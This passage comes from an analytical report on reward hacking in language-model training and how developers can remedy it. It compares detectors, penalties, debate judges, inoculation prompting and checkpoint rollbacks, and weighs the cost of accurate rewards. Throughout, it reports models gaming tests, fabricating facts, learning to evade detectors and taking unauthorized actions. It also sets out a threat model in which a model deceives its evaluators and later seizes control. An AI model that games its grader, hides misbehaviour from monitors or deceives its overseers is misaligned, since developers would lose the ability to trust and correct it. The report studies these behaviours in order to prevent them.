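Repairing an environment mainly takes skilled labour. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro, or about 33 minutes per task, and some of its tests still accepted wrong patches. A repair can also make tests reject correct solutions, as Rajan found, so the environment needs certifying again.

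Removing an environment is much quicker, but the model loses whatever it would have learned there. The loss matters little if many similar tasks remain, but a lot if the faulty tasks are the only ones that train a particular skill.

### Discarding or penalising suspect attempts

If a repair would take too long, developers can run a detector on every attempt and treat the flagged ones differently. The detector can be a judging model or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Take the eight coding attempts from the start of this report, with two real repairs, one fake repair that passes the tests and five failures. The advantages depend on what the developers do with the fake one:

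| Treatment of the fake repair | Each real repair | Fake repair | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward it as a pass | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Score it 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Score it −1 | +1.46 | −1.88 | −0.21 |
| Discard it | +1.58 | No update | −0.63 |

Discarding a fake repair avoids reinforcing it but doesn't train the model against it. If the detector misses the next one, that attempt still gets the full +1.29, with no earlier penalty to counteract it. A penalty does discourage fake repairs, but it also punishes honest work that the detector flags by mistake. A heavy penalty, such as scoring the fake repair −3, would also pull the group average below zero, and the update would then make the ordinary failures slightly more likely.

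Wong, Engels and Nanda compared these treatments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), using programming problems where the model could replace the function that ran the tests. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, ten times in each setting. Correct code earned a reward of 3.0, and code that compiled earned 0.5. With no detector, the model learned to hack in all ten runs.

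They first simulated detectors whose mistakes were random. Suppose that the detector is right 90% of the time, that a flag costs 3.0, and that the model solves 35% of the problems it attempts honestly. The average rewards are then

$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.80 \qquad \text{honest: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

so honest work pays better. At 70% accuracy, the same arithmetic gives 1.40 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt. Doubling the penalty would put honest work ahead again, at −0.25 against −0.70. More generally, with a penalty of 3.0 and a detector of accuracy $q$, honest work pays better only if the model solves more than $2(1-q)$ of the problems. That is 20% of them with the better detector and 60% with the worse one.

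Real detectors did worse than this arithmetic suggests. When Wong and colleagues penalised whatever a probe or a judging model flagged, the model still hacked in most runs, and the trained models solved fewer problems than one trained without the loophole. Simulated detectors that were right only 70% of the time did at least as well as real ones of the same or higher accuracy. A real detector's errors follow a pattern, so a model can learn to evade it. Discarding the attempts that a probe flagged reduced one form of this learning, but the model still hacked in some runs.

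With judging models, discarding was no better than penalties. Light penalties did not stop the hacking. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the detector's score, 40% of runs ended up giving almost only wrong answers.

Two other changes helped, one of which was using a more capable judge. Four judging models did about equally well on a static accuracy test before training, but the model trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of unseen problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained under Qwen3 235B.

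The other change was to use easier problems. Replacing some of the hard problems with easier ones raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without a detector, the share of runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later. The formula explains part of this, since a model that often succeeds honestly has less to gain from a hack. But without a detector a hack always earned more reward, so the rewards for honest solutions probably also helped by reinforcing honest problem-solving before the model discovered the loophole.

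The researchers then combined these changes in two other environments. In one, a medical chat, the grader gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, the grader rewarded biographies for detail, so the model invented facts.

| Environment | Detector | Change in hacking | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | −22.4 points | −1.2 points |
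| Medical chat | Judging model | −23.2 points | None |
| Biographies | Judging model | −86.2 points | Similar to the simpler penalty |
| Biographies | Probe | −9 points | Similar to the simpler penalty |

The probe did badly on biographies because it caught only about 30% of the fabrications that emerged in training. An earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reported that the best interventions matched the performance of a model trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. Wong and colleagues now conclude that no method fully removed hacking without losing some performance, and that detectors can't replace careful design of the environment. They also knew what each loophole was, which made their detectors easier to build and judge than detectors for unknown exploits.

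The variation between runs matters to a company that can afford only one large run. If a setting leads to hacking in 60% of runs, a single trial has a 40% chance of showing no hacking, and the chance that three trials all show none is 6%.

### Helping the grader judge better

When no test can settle whether an answer is good, the reward depends on the judgement of a person or a model, and the remedy is to help them judge. One way is to have another model critique the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that people reviewing code wrote much more comprehensive critiques with a model's help, and that people working with the model invented fewer problems than the model did alone.

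How much people rely on an AI assistant also depends on what it shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that fact-checkers relied too much on an assistant that displayed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led them to trust it more appropriately.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known scientific and technological developments and collecting 507 human judgements across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single model arguing for one answer did not help. Combining several judges by weighted vote raised accuracy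 from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These are the newest measured gains for human judges, and they are smaller than they look. Each question had two options, so guessing would get 50%. If a grader with 57.6% accuracy makes both kinds of error equally often, the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers is only $1 - 0.424 - 0.424$, or about 0.15. At 41.3% the gap would have been negative, so debate turned a grader that would favour wrong answers into one that slightly favours right ones. The researchers also arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, so the gain may be smaller for people who start better informed.

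Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could have been chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A critic helped in three of their five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge then accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, so the method can require little extra computation.

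A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may still fail once a model trains against it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and criticised them, and a weaker judge voted on whether to accept them. If six of eight votes accepted a solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Without a critic, the reward rose while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

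Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for an exact answer checker. The two-point gain is small, but with debate accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. Debate slows training because half of each batch goes to the critic, and the researchers also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. They had to limit the length of critiques because, in early trials without a limit, the critic exploited a new weakness in the judge and won on almost every problem by writing more.

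### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place and changes what using the exploit means. It works like this:

1. Developers add an instruction to the training tasks that permits the exploit. Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour here.
2. The model attempts the tasks with this instruction in its prompt, and may find the exploit sooner than it otherwise would.
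3. The grader rewards the exploit and the update strengthens it, with the instruction still in the prompt.
4. Developers leave the instruction out when they test or deploy the model.

Without the instruction, training can strengthen a disregard for the developers' wishes along with the hack. The instruction makes hacking compatible with doing what the model is told. It may also reduce how much training changes the model's general behaviour, because it already makes the exploit likely.

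*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes work by Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the method's effect to training with any fixed prompt, whatever it says. A model may tie what it learns to that prompt and so show less of the behaviour when the prompt is missing.

The best-known result comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in that study by 75% to 90%, although the models continued to hack. Jose and Stastny found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Over five runs, inoculated models that hacked were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, but many of their models showed little misalignment to begin with, which would make a benefit hard to detect. Anthropic has since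 used the method on released models. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, the company's risk reports describe its use for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

It is less clear whether inoculation also stops the hacking itself. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models exploited the loophole in nearly every attempt during training, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the instruction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found much weaker protection in RL on coding tasks. Inoculated models still hacked in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the prompt, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary model under its training prompt. The inoculated models' results also varied widely within each setting.

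The difference probably arose because the *Countdown-Code* instruction named the file and function to change, so removing the instruction took away the directions as well as the permission. In an environment where the model can find the loophole unaided, it can still do so without the instruction.

Inoculation takes almost no labour, and a general instruction can cover exploits that nobody has identified. But it doesn't correct the reward, so the model still learns the exploit during training instead of the skill that the developers wanted.

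Jose and Stastny used synthetic documents to give this permission in advance. The documents led the model to approve of its own hacks but did not prevent misalignment, so asking a model what it thinks of hacking is a poor test of whether inoculation has worked.

### How the misbehaviour can return

Dubiński and colleagues show that inoculation can leave misbehaviour that appears only when something in the prompt resembles the training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data. Models trained without an inoculation prompt called themselves Hitler in 31% of tests. Adding an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying reduced this to almost nothing in most runs when the tests left the instruction out. When the tests included it, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

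Prompts with a similar form could also bring the persona back, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. When given a harmless request to be funny, some trained copies never called themselves Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of answers, so testing one copy would have been a poor guide to how the rest behaved.

These experiments trained models to imitate examples, mostly written by other models. In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, which seems to help. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt after training on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. When it trained on its own answers, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect.

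Including the reasoning also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% without reasoning to 3.1% with it. But using the same reasoning model's answers with the reasoning removed already lowered the rate to 6.3%, so the reasoning text accounts for only part of the fall. Dubiński and colleagues did not test RL, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much misbehaviour remains in Claude.

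Developers can't easily list the prompts that would bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the strongest are those the model represents internally in much the same way as the inoculation prompt, and that similarity in wording predicts a prompt's strength less well. Inventing a special word for the label doesn't avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried this at an earlier stage of training and found that every related cue it tested increased misalignment.

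*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) partly solves the problem by adding clean examples to the inoculated ones. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in all 36 comparisons on prompts that did not ask for it, and 33 of the reductions were statistically significant.

Tests of an inoculated model should therefore include the inoculation prompt, its opposite and ordinary requests that resemble it. For example, a user might write "just get the tests to pass", which is quite close to the instruction that Jose and Stastny used.

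### Training that rewards good conduct

Developers can also leave the faulty training unchanged and add examples or tasks that reward the behaviour they want. This can take few resources. Anthropic had Claude search for ways to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, including reward hacking and sycophancy, and measured how much of the "safety gap" each method closed. For example, a model that rises from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75% of its gap, because it gains 30 of the 40 missing points. The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

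In a larger test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 for 60 hours. Its best method used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. Anthropic rejected methods that damaged a chosen set of capabilities, but it may have missed damage to others. It also did not test whether the improvement survives extensive RL on other tasks. If a faulty reward is still in use, the model could relearn the misbehaviour during further RL.

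Good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that had learned to hack and gave them further safety training on chat prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Khursheed and colleagues similarly found that questions about a constitution failed to reduce hacking in coding tasks.

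The timing of the good examples may also matter. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, it looked safe on standard questions even when most of the mixture was insecure code. But with only 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. Training on insecure code first and on 10,000 good answers afterwards reduced that figure to 0.41%. The amounts of data differed, so the order may not explain the whole improvement.

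Xiaomi's developers used examples that targeted the fault more directly. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how they collected cases in which the model had hacked, had it reflect on the faulty reasoning, rewrote the step where it went wrong and continued the task from there. They report better alignment. But they also repaired environments and searched them for exploits, so we can't tell from the low rate of hacking in their final run how much the examples contributed.

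Because Hacker Opus behaved well until it could see a grader, developers should also test the effect of good-conduct training with one in view.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Going back to a checkpoint from before the fault removes everything the model has learned since then, good and bad. It is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on new training to cancel the old. Developers lose the computing time spent since that checkpoint, which was three days of training when Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. They also have to correct the reward before they continue, or the model may learn the same habit again.

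Choosing the checkpoint is difficult. Kenton and colleagues could see where accuracy peaked because they had the correct answers to their mathematics problems. They point out that developers usually lack such answers for tasks that need a judging model, and so can't tell when accuracy began to fall. The reward keeps rising even as accuracy falls, so developers need to check every saved checkpoint with some other measure of the fault, such as how often the model adds needless caveats.

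A rollback also doesn't undo behaviour the model has already passed on to other models. The habit of mentioning goblins spread to later OpenAI models through reused answers, and rolling back one model wouldn't have removed those answers from the training data.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

Repairing an environment is preferable when developers know what is wrong with it and will use it again. Repair is most urgent when the grader rewards an exploit every time or when honest success is rare. Detectors miss some exploits. With inoculation, the model still learns the exploit, and a similar prompt may bring back misbehaviour. If a repair would delay the training run too long, removing the environment is usually safer than training on it with a weak detector, unless the environment teaches something that no other task does.

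Limiting the damage makes more sense when no exact repair exists, as with rewards for tone or advice, or when developers suspect exploits they haven't found. It is also the only choice once training has finished and no clean checkpoint remains.

| Fault | Preferred remedy | If that isn't possible | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task has no honest solution | Repair or remove it | Discard its attempts | Whether an independent solver can now pass |
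| The model can read or change the grader's files | Close off access | Penalise or discard detected cases | Whether the model has found another route |
| Tests accept wrong work | Add tests and certify them again | Use a second grader to discard doubtful passes | Whether the new tests reject valid work |
| A judge prefers persuasive answers | Use a stronger judge with a critic | Lower the detector's threshold and add easier tasks | The judge's accuracy on the trained model's answers |
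| Developers suspect exploits but can't identify them | Search for them before continuing | Inoculation prompting | Behaviour under prompts like the inoculation prompt |
| The reward has taught an odd habit | Correct the reward and return to a clean checkpoint | Train on corrected examples | Data that reuses the model's answers |
| Rewards are correct but the model learned the wrong rule | Add tasks where the two rules give different answers | Train on corrected examples | Behaviour on new tasks that separate the rules |
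| A finished model misbehaves and nobody knows why | Return to a clean checkpoint and investigate | Reward good conduct in both chat and agent tasks | Behaviour with and without a visible grader |

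## Deciding how much to spend on accurate rewards

Developers can always spend more money to make their graders slightly better. Whether the next improvement is worth making depends on what it costs, how much it helps the product and how much it lowers the chance of serious harm. Companies and their suppliers have published some cost figures, but there is much less evidence about the safety benefit. Anthropic suspects that its repairs prevented worse incidents, but it hasn't published what the repairs cost in dollars or how much they reduced the risk. None of the cost figures below includes an estimate of the harm prevented, so a cost-effectiveness calculation has to use some invented numbers.

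### What accuracy costs

Much of the cost is skilled labour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report on the pay recruiters advertised in October 2026. The best source on task prices is Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training environments, for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the computing cost of training on a task. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it gains if buyers accept their argument for paying more.

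| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| An hour of an expert's time | Up to $120 for a software engineer, $170 for a physicist, up to $400 for a lawyer |
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A working copy of a website or application | About $20,000, or about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
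| Sole use of an environment | Four to five times the price of shared use |
| Computing time to train on one task | About $2,400 over the task's life |

The lower price for website copies comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. At $20,000 each, 200 copies would cost $4 million.

None of these prices separates the cost of an accurate grader from the cost of the rest of the task. The repair of SWE-bench Pro gives a rough idea of the grader's cost. Engineers spent 404 hours on 731 tasks, which at $120 an hour would come to about $48,000, or $66 a task. A laboratory that hired them through a supplier would pay more. Zhidongxi's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, reports that the supplier Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. At that rate,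 the laboratory would pay about $100 a task. That is cheap compared with a new task, but the repair provided only part of what a training environment needs, because some of the repaired tests still accepted wrong patches.

Ruling out rare exploits costs far more. Suppose that a software engineer takes 20 minutes to read an attempt, at a cost of $40. The number of clean attempts needed to rule out a given exploit rate then implies these costs:

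| Highest plausible exploit rate | Clean attempts | Reviewers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $12,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $1.2 million |

Each tenfold improvement multiplies the cost by ten, and using lawyers at $400 an hour would more than triple every figure. A model can read attempts much more cheaply, but it will pass any exploit it doesn't recognise.

Lost training time is harder to price. Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview and hasn't said what they cost. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. If a single run used 5% of such a budget (an invented share), three days of it would cost about $8 million. Anthropic's month-long environment freeze stopped changes to the environments rather than all training, so its cost was mostly engineers'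 time and delayed improvements.

Some of the most visible pauses in AI training in 2026 had little to do with accurate rewards. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new safeguards add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. Most of the extra computing is for monitoring and isolation. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, and told Axios that it needed the time for real-time monitoring and stronger isolation (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Counting these pauses as spending on better graders would greatly overstate how much accurate rewards cost.

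### What a company gets back

A broken task uses as much computing time as a good one. To estimate the cost, Erdil and colleagues assume that the model makes 64 attempts at each task, each 500,000 tokens long. They value the computing time at $15 per million tokens, the price xAI then charged customers for its model Grok 4. Training on the task once therefore costs $480, and using it in five runs costs $2,400.

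This gives a limit on what a check is worth for efficiency alone. Suppose 10% of tasks are broken and a check finds half of them before training. The check saves an average of $120 a task (0.1 × 0.5 × $2,400), or about the cost of an hour of a software engineer's time. That covers a quick repair like the one on SWE-bench Pro, but not several independent attempts to solve the task or a long search for exploits. The limit falls if computing time is worth less than Erdil and colleagues assume, as it would be for a company that couldn't sell all its spare capacity at full price.

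Erdil and colleagues argue that a company that spends $2,400 on training with a task shouldn't buy a $100 task, because data and computing time are useful only together. In August 2025, they predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain later heard were lower. A higher price also helps only if the supplier spends the extra money improving the task, and the buyer can't easily tell whether it did.

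Better rewards can also improve the model. When the Qwen Team penalised shortcuts, its model solved far more problems without using them. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update within days because inaccurate rewards had made the model sycophantic. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one said it takes many rounds of work to achieve. Several wanted tasks that a model solves in at least 2% to 3% of attempts. That threshold screens out impossible tasks and tasks too hard to learn from, so checking for faulty tasks can also make training more efficient.

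### A break-even rule

Suppose a company spends *C* on accuracy and gets back a commercial benefit *G*. Without the spending, it has a chance *p* of a serious failure that would cause a loss *L*. The spending removes a fraction *d* of that chance. It then pays if

$$p \times d \times L > C - G$$

The following inputs are invented. With *C* = $20 million, *G* = $5 million, *p* = 5% and *d* = 30%, the net cost is $15 million and the spending removes 1.5 percentage points of risk. The loss therefore has to exceed $15 million / 0.015, or $1 billion. Changing one input at a time gives:

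| Input changed | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $1 billion |
| *d* = 3% | $10 billion |
| *p* = 1% | $5 billion |
| *C* = $40 million | $2.3 billion |
| *G* = 0 | $1.3 billion |
| *G* = $15 million | $330 million |

If *G* reaches $20 million, the work pays for itself, and a company should do it whatever it thinks about safety.

To choose between accurate rewards and another way of preventing the same failure, a company mainly needs to know *d*, which the evidence leaves very uncertain. Halving *p*, *d* or *L* has the same effect in the formula, but *p* and *L* matter just as much to every other way of preventing that failure. They help decide how much to spend on safety in total.

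We can estimate *d* by multiplying the share of the risk that comes from reward errors by the share of those errors that the spending removes. If half of the risk comes from reward errors and the spending removes 60% of them, *d* is 30%. If the shares are 10% and 30%, *d* is 3%. This assumes that removing half of the errors removes half of the harm. But a model might learn nearly as much undesired behaviour from a few exploitable tasks as from many, in which case removing half of them would do little to reduce the harm.

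Hacker Opus is the best evidence that reward errors can cause serious misbehaviour. Anthropic ran the same security simulations on the model from before the hacking training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as badly. That comparison supports a causal link, but training on faulty environments alone can't show how much of an ordinary model's risk comes from them.

Other evidence points towards a lower *d*. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in its incidents. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that try to look successful instead of succeeding. Its author is unsure how much of this would remain if developers perfected the incentives in today's training environments. Accurate grading also might not have prevented the growth of reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3.

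The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about *p* than about the largest possible *L*. Forlini reports experts' estimates that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing time to investigate the Hugging Face attack. These estimates exclude the cost of the pause and the damage to other companies, but they are far below $1 billion. A company that considered one such incident almost certain would set *p* near 100%, and with *d* at 30% the loss would have to exceed only $50 million. For rarer failures, a $20 million programme is justified only if the losses would be much larger than any these incidents are known to have caused.

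### Whether extra safety money changes anything

Reward errors are among the few suspected causes of misbehaviour that developers can already find and remove. They can do this without a method of reading a model's motives, and better products recover part of the cost. Research with no commercial return would need a larger safety benefit to justify the same spending.

The commercial return is also a reason for doubt, because companies may do the work anyway. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year. Zhidongxi reports that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. Another $20 million would add only 2% to a $1 billion budget, and a company might use it to replace money it had already planned to spend.

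Commercial pressure doesn't push developers to fix every error, though. Customers complain about broken code, but they have little reason to object to a correct patch that the model copied from the internet. Developers can also decide that keeping up with a competitor's release matters more than another month of checking. Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons to vet its environments, but still produced them faster than it could check them.

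*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) argues that obvious safety measures may be enough to stop a model from insulting customers or deleting their code, and so make it fit for sale, without addressing the risk that it would seize power if it could. If Cotra is right, the commercial incentive to correct reward errors is weaker where the possible loss is largest. Safety money would then do more good if spent on errors that reward deception or breaking limits than on errors that customers will report.

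Money may not be the main constraint either. According to Barber and Denain, suppliers can find experts fairly easily but struggle to manage them and control the quality of their work. One interviewee worried about contractors using language models to do the job for them. A laboratory that doubles its budget without finding more people able to supervise the work could get more tasks with the same proportion of faulty ones.

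### Whether accuracy speeds up capabilities

Barber and Denain call creating good tasks a key bottleneck in making models more capable. Spending that relieves this bottleneck could bring dangerous capabilities before developers know how to control them.

The break-even rule can include this. Suppose that the extra capability raises the chance of a serious failure by a fraction *c*, so that the new chance is

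$$p \times (1-d) \times (1+c)$$

If *c* is 5%, also an invented figure, and *d* is 30%, the chance still falls by 26.5%, and the smallest loss that would justify the spending rises only from $1 billion to $1.13 billion. If *d* is 3%, the chance rises by almost 2%, so no loss, however large, could justify the work on safety grounds. The company might still want it for commercial reasons.

One reply is that companies will train on large numbers of tasks anyway, so a small addition from a safety budget hardly changes the pace. This is plausible, but an addition that small may not noticeably reduce the risk either. A better reply is to choose carefully which errors to fix. Correcting a reward that encourages false claims of success probably does more for safety, relative to any gain in capability, than fixing thousands of tasks with missing files.

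### Errors that the graders cannot see

As developers remove the exploits they can detect, the ones they can't detect make up a larger share of those that remain. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* raises the concern that models may learn which exploits developers can detect and use only the others. Cotra expects something similar if a company penalises a model it catches trying to seize control, since the penalty may teach the model to be more patient. According to Rogero, nobody has found a remedy for reward hacking that keeps working as models rapidly become more capable.

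Removing the detectable exploits can still help if the model can't tell which exploits are detectable. Suppose that cheating earns 1 in the tenth of environments where the grader misses it, and −1 in the rest. A model that cheats everywhere averages −0.8, so if honest work earns 0.3, training favours honesty. But if the model can recognise the environments where the grader misses cheating, training favours cheating only there, because it earns 1 in those environments and honest work earns 0.3.

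The benefit of correcting rewards depends partly on how predictable the remaining gaps are. If a developer repairs every coding task but neglects every writing task, the model can easily learn to exploit only the writing tasks. Varying the checks and rechecking environments that passed before make such a pattern harder to learn. These measures won't help with exploits that no reviewer or monitor can recognise, which may become more common as models improve.

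### Motives that earn the same reward

Even a perfect grader of behaviour can't tell why a model behaved well. Cotra sets out the danger through an imaginary company that uses RL and human feedback to train one model on many kinds of task:

1. The model becomes good at making plans, and behaves safely as far as its evaluators can tell.
2. It comes to understand how its training works and what its evaluators are like.
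3. Because the evaluators make systematic mistakes, deceiving them sometimes earns more than honesty.
4. Training therefore favours a model that looks trustworthy and deceives when that pays. Cotra calls this playing the training game.
5. When people later lose control over what the model does, it has reason to take control itself, whether it wants reward or something else.

Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead, this kind of training produces extremely powerful models, and developers take only basic precautions against it. Cotra makes the assumptions about racing and basic precautions as a starting point for discussion, without claiming that they are true.

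Accurate rewards would remove the advantage of deception in step 3. They wouldn't distinguish a model that means well from one that complies only to score well, because both would behave the same way and earn the same reward. In his 2023 work on scheming, Joe Carlsmith raises the same problem for models that behave well in training to gain power later.

Shuffling the options was enough to expose the model that had learned to choose option A. Telling a model's possible motives apart is much harder, because the test requires the model to believe that nobody is scoring it, and researchers can't be sure whether it does.

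This objection shows that accurate rewards aren't sufficient, but they still affect which kind of model training favours. Suppose two tendencies behave identically except on 10% of tasks, where one makes an honest attempt and earns 0 while the other deceives and earns 1. The deceptive tendency earns 0.1 more on average. Under the growth rule from the earlier cheating example, the ratio of the deceptive tendency to the honest one grows about twentyfold by *s* = 30. If they differ in this way on only 1% of tasks, the ratio grows by only 35%. With a perfect grader, it doesn't change.

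Accurate rewards therefore remove a pressure towards deception but don't change the original mixture of motives. *d* could be large if the danger comes mainly from tendencies that faulty rewards strengthen, or close to zero, even for an excellent grader, if most of the danger comes from models that already comply only for the score. Højmark and colleagues have a way of measuring reward-seeking, but nobody has used it to compare accurate with inaccurate rewards in otherwise identical training.

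### Who is deciding

A laboratory can estimate some of these inputs better than anyone else because it knows how many environments it has flagged, what a lost day of training costs, and whether repairs improved the model. But its own losses may be only a small part of the total. Suppose a failure would cost society $5 billion, including $500 million for the laboratory. With the original invented values for *p* and *d*, the spending prevents an expected loss of $75 million for society but only $7.5 million for the laboratory. Since the net cost is $15 million, a laboratory that counted only its own losses would decline to spend the money, even though the benefit to society is five times the net cost.

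A regulator can narrow this difference by making the company liable for more of the damage or by requiring certain checks. It could also require companies to report how many environments they flagged, how often each fault changed a reward and how many warnings reviewers dismissed. Anthropic's figure of more than 10% would be much more informative with those details. However, penalising high fault rates would give companies a reason to search less thoroughly. It would be safer to ask how thoroughly a company searched and to have someone independent recheck a sample.

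The spending is harder for an outside funder to justify. The commercial benefit goes to the laboratory, and the funder should count only the improvement that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Suppose a funder pays the whole $20 million, but the laboratory would have done 80% of the work anyway. The funder's *d* is then 6% instead of 30%, and the loss has to exceed $20 million / (0.05 × 0.06), or about $6.7 billion, for the spending to be worthwhile.

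A funder can avoid much of this by paying for things that no single laboratory has reason to buy, such as public tools for finding exploits and repairs to training sets that several developers use. Sole use of an environment costs four to five times as much as shared use, but a laboratory that wants an advantage over its competitors may pay the extra to keep a well-made environment to itself. A funder has reason to prefer shared environments, because one repair to a shared environment protects every model that trains on it.

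### Where the next dollar does most

The useful comparison is between what the next dollar would achieve on each option, because the first checks on an unvetted environment find far more problems than the hundredth.

| Next dollar | Most useful when | Least useful when |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate rewards | A known exploit pays better than honest work, in tasks the company will reuse | The remaining errors are rare or nobody can recognise them |
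| Limiting the damage | Developers suspect exploits they can't find, or training has finished | The model acts where nobody has installed the protection |
| Independent audit | The company doesn't know its own fault rate, or has reason to understate it | Nobody will act on the findings |

Some damage-limiting measures, such as inoculation prompting, cost so little that they should come before expensive work on graders. Isolation can also be very effective against a particular kind of failure. Anthropic's assessment is that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Checking the connection would have removed nearly all of that risk, probably for a tiny fraction of $20 million.

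That advantage disappears when a model needs internet access to do its job. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but a model's reasoning can still mislead a monitor. Monitoring can also be expensive. If OpenAI's 20% figure applied, monitoring $100 million worth of training would cost $20 million, as much as the accuracy programme in the example.

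Spending on accuracy brings longer-lasting benefits if it goes into software and review procedures that many tasks share. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so an expensive repair to a single task may soon be worthless. A shared tool that hides reference answers from the model also protects later tasks.

An independent audit can find problems a company has missed, though it doesn't fix them. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, before METR's investigation had produced any findings. The agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic hasn't announced a price for the audit, so outsiders can't compare its cost with that of more grading work.

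The break-even rule can still be used to estimate how much such information might be worth. Suppose a company thinks *d* is equally likely to be 30% or 3%, and *L* is $3 billion, again an invented figure. With the other inputs unchanged, the $20 million programme gains $30 million if *d* is 30% and loses $10.5 million if it is 3%. If the company goes ahead without knowing *d*, it gains $9.75 million on average. If it learned *d* first, it would go ahead only at 30% and gain $15 million on average, so it could pay up to $5.25 million to find out.

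No audit would settle *d* completely, but the experiment that varies the share of faulty tasks would measure it more directly. A laboratory could run that experiment at a smaller scale before committing to the full programme. The result would also be useful to every other laboratory, so an outside funder would have a good reason to pay for the experiment.
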